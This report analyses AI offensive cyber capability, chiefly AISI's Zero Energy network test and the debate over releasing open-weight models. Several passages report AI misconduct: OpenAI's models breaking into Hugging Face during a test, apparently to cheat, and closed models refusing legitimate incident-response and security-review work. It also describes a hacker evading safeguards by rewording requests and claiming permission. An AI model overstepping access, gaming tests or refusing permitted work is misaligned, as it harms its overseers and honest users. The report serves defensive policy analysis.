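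The network has separate sections for the company's offices, administrators and researchers, each with its own system of Windows accounts. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software monitors the machines for attacks. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no password. To succeed, it must recover the stored, scrambled password of the research section's main administrator, which would give it control of that section's Windows machines.

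GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July, failed every time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security. Given twelve successes in twelve runs, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is very likely above about 78%.

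A router misconfiguration gave the models an advantage that AISI did not intend. They could disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, and so reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Mathur quotes AISI as saying that the models began "from a position of assumed compromise". Real networks contain such mistakes, and the people who reviewed this network also missed the error, so the result is still useful to people defending networks that appear secure. But the test does not show whether the models would have got in from outside. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

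AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching. Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, was off for technical reasons, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

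### When open-weight models might do the same

In NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), quoted by Help Net Security, Haigh forecasts that abilities comparable to Astra's "will likely become available in open models during 2027", because open-weight releases trail closed ones by four to six months.

GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026, and the forecast would fail only if the lag exceeded 13 months. A lag of four to six months points to a date between mid-March and mid-May 2027. The seven months that AISI measured on simulated networks would mean mid-June, CAISI's eight months for all subjects would mean mid-July, and ten months, the longest lag that AISI found in 2025, would mean mid-September. June is a better central guess than March because Zero Energy is a long network attack.

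The lag figures also suggest that current open-weight models would fail. If they trail closed models by four to seven months, the best ones available in early December should resemble closed models from May to August. One of those, GPT-5.6 Sol from July, never succeeded.

All these dates assume that open-weight models will keep catching up at the usual rate after an unusually large jump. AISI warned that its lag estimate is "not predictive" of whether they will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Results on The Last Ones offer a partial check. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three runs in ten. Three months later, Kimi K3 still fell short of both figures.

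GLM-5.3 appeared in August, about four months after the first Mythos model, and in Anthropic's test it came within two percentage points of Mythos at producing working attacks. For this skill, the delay was about what AISI's estimate of the lag would predict. No government has published GLM-5.3's results on The Last Ones, which tests long attacks, so there is no comparable evidence for those.

Open-weight progress could also slow. thezvi attributes many of Kimi K3's gains to its size, which at 2.8 trillion parameters made it the largest open-weight model yet, and thinks it will be a while before Moonshot AI can make such a leap again. thezvi also sees signs of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. If closed developers made their best models harder to distill, the lag might grow.

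However, officials have recently underestimated how quickly AI models are improving. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said nobody had expected a model to solve Zero Energy until 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*. On balance, the NCSC's forecast looks sound, and an open-weight model that can solve Zero Energy is more likely to arrive early in the forecast window than after it.

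The date such a model arrives would not show when attacks using it began. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper that models the costs and benefits of releasing weights, separates three things: the lag between releases, the time attackers need to find an adequate substitute by any route, and actual attacks.

AISI can check the forecast by running each leading open-weight model on Zero Energy as soon as its weights are public. It should keep using the December version, including the router mistake. If a model were tested only on a corrected network and failed, it would be unclear whether it was weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra or had faced a harder test.

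## What observed crime and defence show about open-weight models

Records of real attacks are the only direct evidence of whether and how soon criminals adopt capable open-weight models. Unlike tests with volunteers, they cover people who are after a victim's money. But these records have no control group, so they seldom show what the same criminal would have achieved without AI. They also miss attacks in which the AI left no trace.

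Most of the records come from companies. A developer can search its customers' conversations, a security firm can examine what an intruder left behind, and anyone can scan the internet for servers that run AI models.

### Accounts that Anthropic banned

The most detailed figures come from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* by Guru, Moix and Klein (2026). They analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched each account's behaviour to ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Anthropic chose accounts whose activity it knew in enough detail, so they are not a random sample of those it banned.

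Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100 based on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. For it to explain all of the rise, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times as good at catching higher-risk accounts relative to low-risk ones, because the odds that an account in the sample was higher-risk went from 0.50 to 1.28. That would be a big change in six months, so some of the rise is probably real. But the score partly depends on how much the model contributed, so the same criminal making the same request could have scored higher because Claude had improved. A high score also doesn't mean that an attack succeeded, since an account can get one without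 any known victim.

The accounts' uses of Claude are more informative. About two-thirds (560) used it to develop malware, but only 54, or 6.5%, used it to move from machine to machine inside a network, which is one of the steps where a novice attacking the accountancy firm would probably fail. Most of these criminals, then, were not getting AI help where it might have mattered most. Some may not have needed it and others may never have got that far, but the records don't show which.

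Four-fifths of the accounts used Claude Code, so RAND's retest with an agent resembles real misuse more closely than its original chatbot trial does. Technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation. This does not confirm that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts, because everyone in the data used Claude and the score does not measure success.

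All these figures concern a closed model, so they are relevant to open ones only if criminals would use both in much the same way. One case suggests they could. An espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, although it used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts. It stood out because it had connected Claude Code to open-source hacking tools and let the agent carry out many stages of an attack on its own. Someone could replace Claude with an open-weight model, though a weaker one would presumably fail more often.

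### Attacks that investigators examined

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes criminals who planned to attack many organisations at once through a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers. Their script bypassed two-factor authentication in a widely used administration tool, but the attacker still needed a valid password. Google told the vendor about the flaw and may have stopped the criminals before they exploited it.

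Google inferred from the script's style that an AI model had helped write it. The code was full of explanatory comments, followed a textbook format and included an invented severity score. Google is highly confident in this inference and does not believe the model was its own Gemini, but it did not identify the model. The case is good evidence that criminals use AI to find and exploit flaws, but it doesn't show whether they use open-weight models to do so. A more careful criminal could have removed some of the signs of AI use by deleting the comments.

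Two cases in the same report suggest that some attackers prefer commercial models to open-weight ones. One group linked to China tried to use a script that registers premium AI accounts and immediately cancels them. Another used software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. They probably wouldn't have gone to this trouble if free open-weight models had served them equally well. But the report came out a month before GLM-5.2, so this preference may have weakened since.

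The clearest example of an unskilled person succeeding with AI is a young man in Addis Ababa who used Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to hack at least 14 companies. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes how the research group OALABS obtained his working directory. Many of his prompts were vague, and OALABS concluded that the AI agent supplied much of the technical skill he appeared to lack. He also carelessly edited his CV on the hijacked computer he used to launch his attacks.

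Safeguards barely slowed him down. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Each time, he reworded the request and stressed that he had permission to do the work. A single case cannot show how often such attempts succeed, because failed ones don't get reported.

Uren argues that this hacker could now easily do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs locally. The files contain no evidence for this prediction. It is plausible for simple break-ins, given how well larger open-weight models do on narrow tasks, but the hacker relied on the model to fill in whatever he left out, and a weaker model might have filled in less.

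Other reports of AI-driven crime are harder to assess. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* describes JadePuffer, an attack in which one hacker used AI agents to automate most of a ransomware operation, according to the security company Sysdig. An agent rewrote a piece of attack code in 31 seconds. Aaron Walton, an analyst at another security company, Expel, pointed to some odd details: the attacker had not encrypted the data in a way that would let the victim recover it, and the bitcoin address for the ransom may have been a hallucination, in which case the hacker could not have collected a ransom through it.

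#### Forum talk and advertising

Walton told Axios that users of hacker forums compare models and trade jailbreaks. He thinks hackers are still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT, because using open models takes considerable expertise and computing power. This fits what Google saw, but it is one analyst's impression rather than a count. Forum posts may also be unrepresentative, since people who already have a model working have less reason to ask about it. A systematic study would need to sample posts over time and separate accounts of actual use from questions, boasts and advertisements.

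Advertisements for criminal AI tools are poor evidence of which models the tools run on. Sellers promoted a toolkit called Xanthorox as custom-built offensive AI, but ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that it ran on public models, including Gemini, combined with open-source tools. Sellers have a reason to hide this, because buyers who knew could use the same models directly. A supposedly secret criminal model could also turn out to be a renamed copy of a free one.

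CBS News found that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", the name for models modified to remove their refusals. This count does not measure how many criminals use such models. Many are probably variants of the same few originals, and researchers and hobbyists also download them.

### Open-weight models on exposed servers

SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* reports a survey of open-weight models in use. Over 293 days, SentinelOne and the internet-mapping company Censys scanned for computers running Ollama, a free program for running AI models on one's own hardware. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. The scans found 175,108 hosts open to the internet in 130 countries.

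The total of 175,108 includes every host that appeared at any point. More than a third appeared only once, while a persistent group of about 23,000 produced roughly three-quarters of all observations. An earlier survey, Censys' *Ollama Drama*, had found 10,600 exposed instances, 1,500 of which replied to a test question. Because the larger figure accumulated over many months, it does not show a sixteenfold increase. The 23,000 persistent hosts are a fairer, though still rough, comparison.

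In the survey, researchers could read the system prompts, the standing instructions that govern a model's behaviour, for roughly a quarter of the models they observed, according to a Reuters story carried by Newsmax. They judged that 7.5% of those prompts could enable harmful activity. That is about 1.9% of all the models observed, but the prompts for the other three-quarters are unknown. The overall figure would be 7.5% only if the unread prompts could enable harm at the same rate.

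The 7.5% refers to models, and a typical host had two or three, so multiplying it by the 175,108 hosts would not give the number of dangerous servers. SentinelOne found at least 201 hosts, about 0.1% of the total, with standard "uncensored" prompts that remove a model's restrictions. Even these hosts were not necessarily run by criminals, since a novelist or a security researcher may want an uncensored model, and the scans recorded how the models were configured but not what people asked them to do.

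A criminal can also send requests to an exposed server at the owner's expense instead of buying or renting hardware. But most of the models were small, most commonly 8 to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. Models this small can write spam and phishing messages in bulk, but they are unlikely to carry out a long network attack. SentinelOne considers the most severe risk to be exposed servers that let a model use tools but do not properly check who is sending requests, because a stranger could make the model run code or reveal the owner's data. Nearly half of the servers advertised tool use.

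The survey missed any server whose owner had set it up properly. A competent criminal would leave Ollama on its default setting, where an internet scan would not find it.

### Why misuse of open models is harder to see

*Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, reports that most documented criminal use of AI has involved closed models. It cites an assessment in which the NCSC expects the spread of open-source and commercial models to make cyber intrusion accessible to more people. This forecast covers both kinds of model together and does not show which kind attackers are using now.

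Records of misuse probably over-represent closed models, because their developers can monitor use and publish what they find, while nobody can monitor open-weight models on private hardware in the same way. The bias could be very large. Suppose that 1,000 criminals use closed models and 1,000 use open-weight ones, and that investigators identify the model in 10% of the closed cases but only 0.5% of the open-weight ones. They would document 100 cases with closed models and five with open-weight models, so about 95% of the documented misuse would involve closed models even though criminals used both equally. These detection rates are invented, but nobody knows the real ones, so the published cases cannot establish how common open-weight misuse is.

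The victim of an AI-driven attack may learn little about the model behind it. In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's internal systems, stole credentials and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company had more than 17,000 recorded events from the attacker but still did not know whether the agent used a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open one.

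OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, apparently to find solutions that would let them cheat. Its security team had noticed the unusual activity internally. If a criminal had run an open-weight model on private hardware, no developer would have had logs to check, and Hugging Face might never have identified the model.

### How to tell rare use from unseen use

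Better evidence would come from sources that are about equally likely to reveal the use of an open model or a closed one. Computers seized by police are a good example, because they may contain both downloaded weights and records of chats with commercial services. The files from Addis Ababa were evidence of this kind, and they revealed the use of closed models independently of any reports from Anthropic or OpenAI.

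A modest number of such cases would be informative. If police examined 100 computers belonging to attackers who had used AI and found no open-weight model on any of them, the true share among similar attackers would very probably be below about 3%. But police tend to catch careless attackers, and someone who rents a server for each attack may leave little evidence on a laptop. Investigators of break-ins could help by routinely recording which model the attacker used and how they identified it, or that they could not identify it.

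Technical tracing might also help. AISI describes methods for identifying which original model a modified one came from and for embedding a watermark in a model's weights. It compares these methods to fingerprinting in criminal forensics and warns that people can get around them with some effort. They would be most useful when investigators have recovered a copy of the model, and much less useful when they have only a ransom note.

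Researchers could also run exposed Ollama servers as decoys and record what strangers ask the models to do. This would measure actual use, at least among people who hijack other people's machines, while the server survey measures only opportunity. If the decoys received thousands of requests for phishing emails and almost none for attack code, that would suggest criminals mainly use small open models to write messages. The decoys would reveal little about criminals who run GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 privately.

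### Defenders who used open-weight models

Documented defensive use is easier to find, partly because defenders have no reason to hide it. The best-known case is Hugging Face's response to the July intrusion. The company first tried to analyse the attacker's activity by sending large amounts of real attack code to closed models. The providers' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused much of the work.

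Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the later technical account, which says investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions. The attacker had split up and encrypted its commands, and GLM-5.2 in particular helped the investigators decipher most of them.

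This is strong evidence that an open-weight model was useful in a real emergency. It doesn't show that GLM-5.2 was better at the work than the closed models would have been without their safeguards. Hugging Face also had the hardware and expertise to run a very large model at short notice, which the accountancy firm with forty computers lacks. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model before an attack.

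A software team met similar refusals, described in The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, when it asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to review the security of its own open-source project. One stopped work early and the other tried to switch to a less capable model. By contrast, the hacker in Addis Ababa had met ten objections in over 1,000 sessions. He was using older models, so the difference may reflect safeguards that have since been tightened, but it suggests that much of the burden of refusals can fall on honest users. CAISI had found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let it work on attack code, which made it useful to Hugging Face and could make it just as useful to a criminal.

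Security companies also use open-weight models to look for flaws before criminals find them. Tenzai, an Israeli start-up, came first in the third-quarter rankings of HackerOne, a platform that rewards people for reporting security flaws. Tenzai used GLM-5.2, according to SBS's *중 개방형 AI모델 쓴 보안업체, 해커 경쟁서 1위*. Metz's *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI* reports that the contest lasted three months and involved networks belonging to government agencies, banks, airlines and other organisations. These were live systems, unlike the simulated ones AISI and CAISI use, so the result shows that an open-weight model can help experts find real weaknesses.

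Before GLM-5.2 existed, Tenzai announced that its system had ranked in the top 1% in six hacking competitions, so its later success with GLM-5.2 does not show how much the model contributed. An earlier AI system, XBOW, reached the top of HackerOne's US rankings after reporting 285 vulnerabilities. In NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW, attributes that success to conventional software that checked whether each flaw was real. Tenzai could measure the model's contribution by running its system on the same targets with GLM-5.2 and then with a closed model.

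Z.ai has reported the largest numbers. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), the company used GLM-5.3 to search 269 software projects and found 2,436 vulnerabilities, some of them about 40 years old. It rated 1,097 as medium or high severity. These are the developer's own figures, and they don't show how many of the flaws have been fixed. Until a project's maintainers repair a flaw and its users install the update, an attacker who runs GLM-5.3 on the same code may find it too.

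## The arguments over releasing weights while the risk is uncertain

A developer has to decide whether to publish a model's weights before anyone can know how much crime the release would cause. Some people would allow the release unless critics can show added harm. Others would withhold any model above a certain level of ability, or delay its release so that defenders can prepare. Still others expect criminals to get capable models anyway and would rather put the effort into security.

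### Release unless someone shows added risk

Most arguments for release rest on marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what exists without them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing it. An analyst identifies the threat, describes the existing risk without open models, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how defenders could respond, and states the uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete, including the one on cyberattacks.

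In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied their method to automated searches for software flaws. They judged the added risk low because free tools could already do this, and a company monitoring a closed model would struggle to tell a criminal's search from a defender's. They knew of no criminal who had succeeded with an open model. But they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not greatly favour attackers. GLM-5.3 has since found more than 2,000 vulnerabilities for its developer, so their 2024 judgment is out of date even if the method is still sound. They also warned that the method cannot settle a release decision, because it does not weigh the risk against the benefits.

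NTIA reached a similar view the same year in *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, a report required by President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The report considers three options: restricting weights, monitoring the field while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. NTIA chose monitoring because it had too little evidence of marginal risk either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently. NTIA wrote that limits on sharing weights "should require significant evidence of risk", and a ban would also have prevented researchers from gathering that evidence.

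In its *Background*, NTIA defined marginal risk strictly, counting a risk only if it exceeded the risk from closed models, other technologies and open-weight models that people could already download. NTIA recognised the drawback of waiting for proof. Because researchers mostly study models that are already out, evidence that would justify restricting a model might appear only after its release.

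NTIA's report advised against restrictions on the understanding that the government would monitor the risks. It wanted the government to choose indicators of risk, and thresholds for acting on them, in advance, but admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and by November 2026 CAISI, the office best placed to do the monitoring, had stopped publishing its research. The report gives much weaker support to releasing weights when nobody is monitoring the risks.

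Kimi K3's launch in July 2026 revived the argument over releasing model weights. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration had weighed action against open models, including sanctions on some Chinese laboratories. Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, published by Microsoft as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that 25 companies signed at first. PPC Land soon counted 77 signatories, and there were more than 270 by 3 August.

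The signatories argued that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and let customers control their own data. They wrote that "defenders need access to models with comparable capabilities" because attackers already use advanced AI. They also said that intruders can breach closed models too, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They acknowledged that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That same month, closed models refused to help Hugging Face investigate a break-in, which is better evidence for their point about defenders than anything in the letter.

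The signatories also compared open weights with open-source software, which many people can inspect and improve. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation similarly argued in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* that people can fix an open model's flaws because everyone can see them. This argument applies to flaws that harm users, who want them repaired, but not to misuse, because a criminal with a copy that never refuses has no reason to install a safer version.

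The marginal-risk argument also requires comparing models with existing tools, which Tse and colleagues note most evaluations still do not do systematically. OpenAI made such a comparison before releasing gpt-oss, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that it relied on "a moving target" and had no external oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

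The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that small increases in risk can add up to a large one when the baseline for comparison keeps shifting. NTIA had already cautioned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another.

### Hold back above a capability threshold

A developer can release a closed model later but cannot take back weights it has already published. AISI writes that releasing models that are highly capable at cyber tasks "creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards are "effectively meaningless" once the weights are open. Özcan and colleagues conclude that developers should open a model only when they have credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks.

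Anthropic did not sign the July letter. Three days after it appeared, the company published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good and agreed with much of what the letter said about access, competition and control. He worried most that authoritarian governments would build the most powerful AI, whether or not they published the weights.

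His second worry was misuse. He accepted that open weights may be riskier than closed ones, because they are hard to monitor and nobody can withdraw them. But he thought banning American companies from using Chinese models would do nothing to stop criminals, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones committing the crimes. He wanted mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend).

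Amodei also disputed the letter's claim that wide access favours defenders. He thought attackers were at least as likely to gain more from it. He gave an example from biology, where a model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly while a defence would take years. The comparison with hacking is imperfect, because a programmer can sometimes repair a software flaw within hours, although getting everyone to install the repair takes much longer.

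Amodei did not say what should happen to a model that fails the tests. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* points out that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so supporting only models without those abilities doesn't settle what to do about models that have them. If a failed test blocks publication, Amodei's proposal amounts to a ban above a threshold, though not a ban on open weights as such; otherwise, the test only provides advance warning. He did mention research into training methods that might make open-weight models safer, and a developer could perhaps use them to fix a model that fails.

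Anthropic sells closed models and would gain if open ones disappeared. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". This commercial interest is a reason to examine Anthropic's arguments closely, but it does not refute them. Nor does commercial interest predict who signed the letter. Google and OpenAI offer mostly closed models, yet both signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

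A threshold is hard to enforce when other developers don't have to follow it. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global, with the Chinese government's agreement. If only American companies held back, honest users would lose American models while criminals downloaded Chinese ones. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* goes further and treats the loss of innovation and liberty from restrictions as a greater risk than open models. It doesn't measure either risk, so its ranking reflects priorities more than evidence.

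Any rule against publishing dangerous models also needs a threshold. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one run out of ten. A rule against publishing any model that can finish it would have blocked Kimi K3, while a rule against publishing models that finish more than half their runs would have allowed it. The first rule would catch more of the dangerous models, but its outcome may depend on one lucky run and on how many attempts the testers make.

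### Delay while defenders prepare

Delaying release is a more modest proposal, because it accepts that the weights will eventually come out. In 2024, NTIA called the lag between closed and open models the "policymaking runway" and noted that restrictions work best before an ability appears in any open-weight model. If a developer waits longer, defenders get more months to use the best closed models. The think tank CSIS, in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, also wants defenders to act quickly, since most assessments it considered predicted that China would match the leading models in less than a year.

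The value of those months depends on how quickly people fix vulnerabilities. The best public figures come from Anthropic, which uses its models, including Mythos Preview, to search open-source software for vulnerabilities and reports them to the maintainers. By 22 May 2026, it had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of 97 patches, according to a copy of its figures on the security site Openwall (2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026).

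The share of flaws with a known patch had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had tripled from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Maintainers had had little time to deal with the newer flaws. But even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws from the first 1,596, about 60% of those would still have had no known patch after more than five months. Anthropic may not hear of every repair, so the true share without a patch could be lower.

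Handling reports of software flaws now takes longer than finding the flaws. According to Aspen Digital, a policy programme, several maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly because they could not keep up. A longer delay before releasing weights would not help much if the same few volunteers spent it receiving more reports.

Organisations then have to install each patch. CyberScoop reports that in a Verizon study of more than 13,000 organisations, only 26% of critical flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting were fully fixed in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. This median presumably excludes flaws left unfixed, which would make the real delay longer. Attackers are much faster. Aspen Digital cites a tracker that puts the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first exploitation at under a day.

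Researchers conventionally wait 90 days after discovering a flaw before publishing it, as Anthropic explains in an update on its search. If maintainers use all 90 days and a typical organisation takes another 43 to install the patch, the process takes 133 days. A four-month delay would be too short even for a flaw reported on the first day. A six-month delay would be long enough for flaws reported in roughly the first seven weeks.

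A few months can protect organisations that patch quickly, but are not long enough to clear the backlog. They may be more useful for measures that do not depend on a maintainer, such as requiring a second login step, keeping a backup offline or disconnecting a machine that no longer gets updates. The accountancy firm with forty computers could do all three in a few weeks if it were advised to.

A rush to patch also creates a risk, because attackers can learn from every published fix where the flaw was. If defenders publish thousands of fixes just before a capable open-weight model comes out, organisations that install them slowly could be in more danger than before.

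Delaying a release can still be worthwhile if it gives testers more time, even if no one uses the delay to patch software. UK AISI and CAISI had only 11 days to test Kimi K3 before its weights were due to be released. A longer interval might have let them arrange the cyber tests they missed.

### Accept diffusion and spend on security

Uren argues in the Seriously Risky Business newsletter on Lawfare that governments should stop trying to control who gets capable models. He calls trying to keep dangerous ones from criminals "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to prepare for a world where anyone can run a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. He thinks they should focus less on strict safeguards and export bans and more on securing public and private systems, which he admits will be "a heavy lift".

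Uren also argues that nobody can tell criminal hacking from authorised testing without knowing the user's intent, so stricter safeguards would obstruct many honest people and still miss criminals who lie well. The hacker in Addis Ababa, for example, got past closed models' safeguards by claiming to have permission.

Aspen Digital makes a similar argument and is more specific about the spending. It wants the US government to give operators of critical infrastructure AI tools, training and help checking the results. The checking matters because a model reports many more possible flaws than anyone can act on. Anthropic's search had found about 23,000 possible vulnerabilities by May, of which reviewers had confirmed 1,587 as serious. A water company that received a similar list of possible vulnerabilities, but had no one to check them, would be little safer.

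Better security protects against attackers who use closed models, open models or no AI at all, so supporters of every other position can favour it too. The disagreement is over whether it should replace limits on release. Uren's argument is strongest for abilities that are already public. Nobody can recall GLM-5.2, and rules about future models will not affect the people who have it. But that does not show that developers should release a much more capable model as soon as possible. Even if criminals will eventually get such a model, a delay could still prevent a lot of crime.

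Spending on security has the same problem as delay, which is that organisations are slow to improve their defences. Verizon's figures got worse in 2025, even though organisations already had strong reasons to patch flaws that attackers were exploiting. The NCSC expects open-weight models to match GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability during 2027, and most organisations cannot replace old systems and train staff that quickly. A large bank could buy better protection in time. Many small firms could not, so accepting diffusion would leave them with much of the loss.

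### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose releasing a model brings 100 units of benefit but has a 30% chance of also causing 300 units of harm that would not otherwise have happened.

release now = 100 − 0.3 × 300 = 10

The developer could instead wait for a perfect test, at a cost of 10, and release the model only if the test showed it to be harmless, which would happen 70% of the time.

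wait for the test = 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60

Waiting is worth much more, because the test prevents a release that would do 200 units more harm than good. If equivalent models were already public, the same bad outcome would add only 30 units of harm.

release now = 100 − 0.3 × 30 = 91

wait for the test = 91 − 10 = 81

The test has become a waste of money because the developer would release the model whatever the result. Even if the model makes cybercrime easier, the benefit of releasing it exceeds the harm.

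Two people can agree about a model's abilities and benefits and still disagree about releasing it, because one thinks criminals already have something just as good. With these numbers, waiting for the perfect test is better only if the added harm exceeds about 133 units, where 0.3 × (harm − 100) equals the loss of 10.

Real tests make mistakes. If a test misses half of the harmful models and wrongly fails 30% of the harmless ones, waiting for it is worth slightly less than releasing immediately:

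wait for a poor test = 0.7 × 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0.5 × (100 − 300) − 10 = 9

The hypothetical trial described earlier, with 40 people in each group, would do better than this. It had 44% power, so it would miss 56% of models that raise novices' success rate by 18 points, but it would wrongly flag only about 2.5% of models that give no uplift. If the harmful models here give that 18-point uplift and the harmless ones give none, waiting for the trial is worth about 25. Even a fairly weak trial can be worthwhile when the possible harm is large, provided it costs no more than 10.

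That condition often isn't met. The perfect test stops being worthwhile once the loss from waiting exceeds 60 units, which could happen if a trial took a year and the model's useful life was mostly over by then. The loss from a two-week automated test is far smaller. Delay could also be worthwhile without a test, but if the loss from waiting is 10 units, defenders would have to use the time to reduce the possible harm from 300 units to below about 267. Organisations patch slowly, so even that modest reduction isn't certain.

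A single figure for expected harm does not show whether a disaster is possible. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that AI developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled attack as a credible concern. If a release had 100 units of benefit, a 1% chance of 10,000 units of harm would cancel the entire expected benefit, and no trial of ordinary size could detect the difference between a 1% chance and none.

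The example also combines gains and losses that fall on different people. The developer and its users get most of the benefit, while the victims of any attack may never have heard of the model. A developer that ignored the victims would value immediate release at 100 in both cases and see no reason to pay for a test.

### Who should bear the burden of proof

RAND's trial found no significant difference in completion on the harder attack chains. If an open-weight model produced the same result, the trial would neither have shown uplift nor ruled it out. The argument over releasing the weights would then depend on whether critics had to show uplift or the developer had to rule it out.

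NTIA and the signatories of the July letter would require proof from those who want restrictions, while Özcan and colleagues would require it from the developer and warn against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), by researchers who work on safeguards, describes the extra risk of open weights over closed ones as unclear.

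If critics must prove harm, a developer has little reason to run a good trial. A small trial will probably find nothing significant, and running none costs even less. Proof from real attacks would come only after the release, if at all, because investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used.

Requiring the developer to prove safety has the opposite problem. In the earlier example, showing that uplift was below five percentage points took about 1,000 people per group. Few companies would pay for a test that large and no university could, so the rule would in effect ban releasing weights. The harm from a ban is also hard to see, because nobody counts the break-ins that a defender would have stopped with a better model.

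An inconclusive trial still carries some information. Suppose again that a model has a 30% chance of being harmful, and that the trial with 44% power finds no significant uplift. The chance that the model is harmful falls to about 20%:

0.3 × 0.56 ÷ (0.3 × 0.56 + 0.7 × 0.975) ≈ 0.20

After an inconclusive test result, releasing the model is worth about 41 units if the possible harm is 300, but loses about 19 if the possible harm is 600. The same result therefore favours release in the first case and withholding in the second, so a fixed rule about who bears the burden of proof would give the wrong answer in one of them.

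A better rule would make the burden of proof depend on how much more capable a model is than those people can already download. If it only matches existing open models, the added harm is probably small, and critics should have to show otherwise. If it is clearly more capable, the developer should have to produce evidence first, because only the developer can let outsiders test the weights before publication. That evidence need not prove the model safe, but a reasonable minimum would be automated tests by an independent institute and a repeat of RAND's agent experiment.

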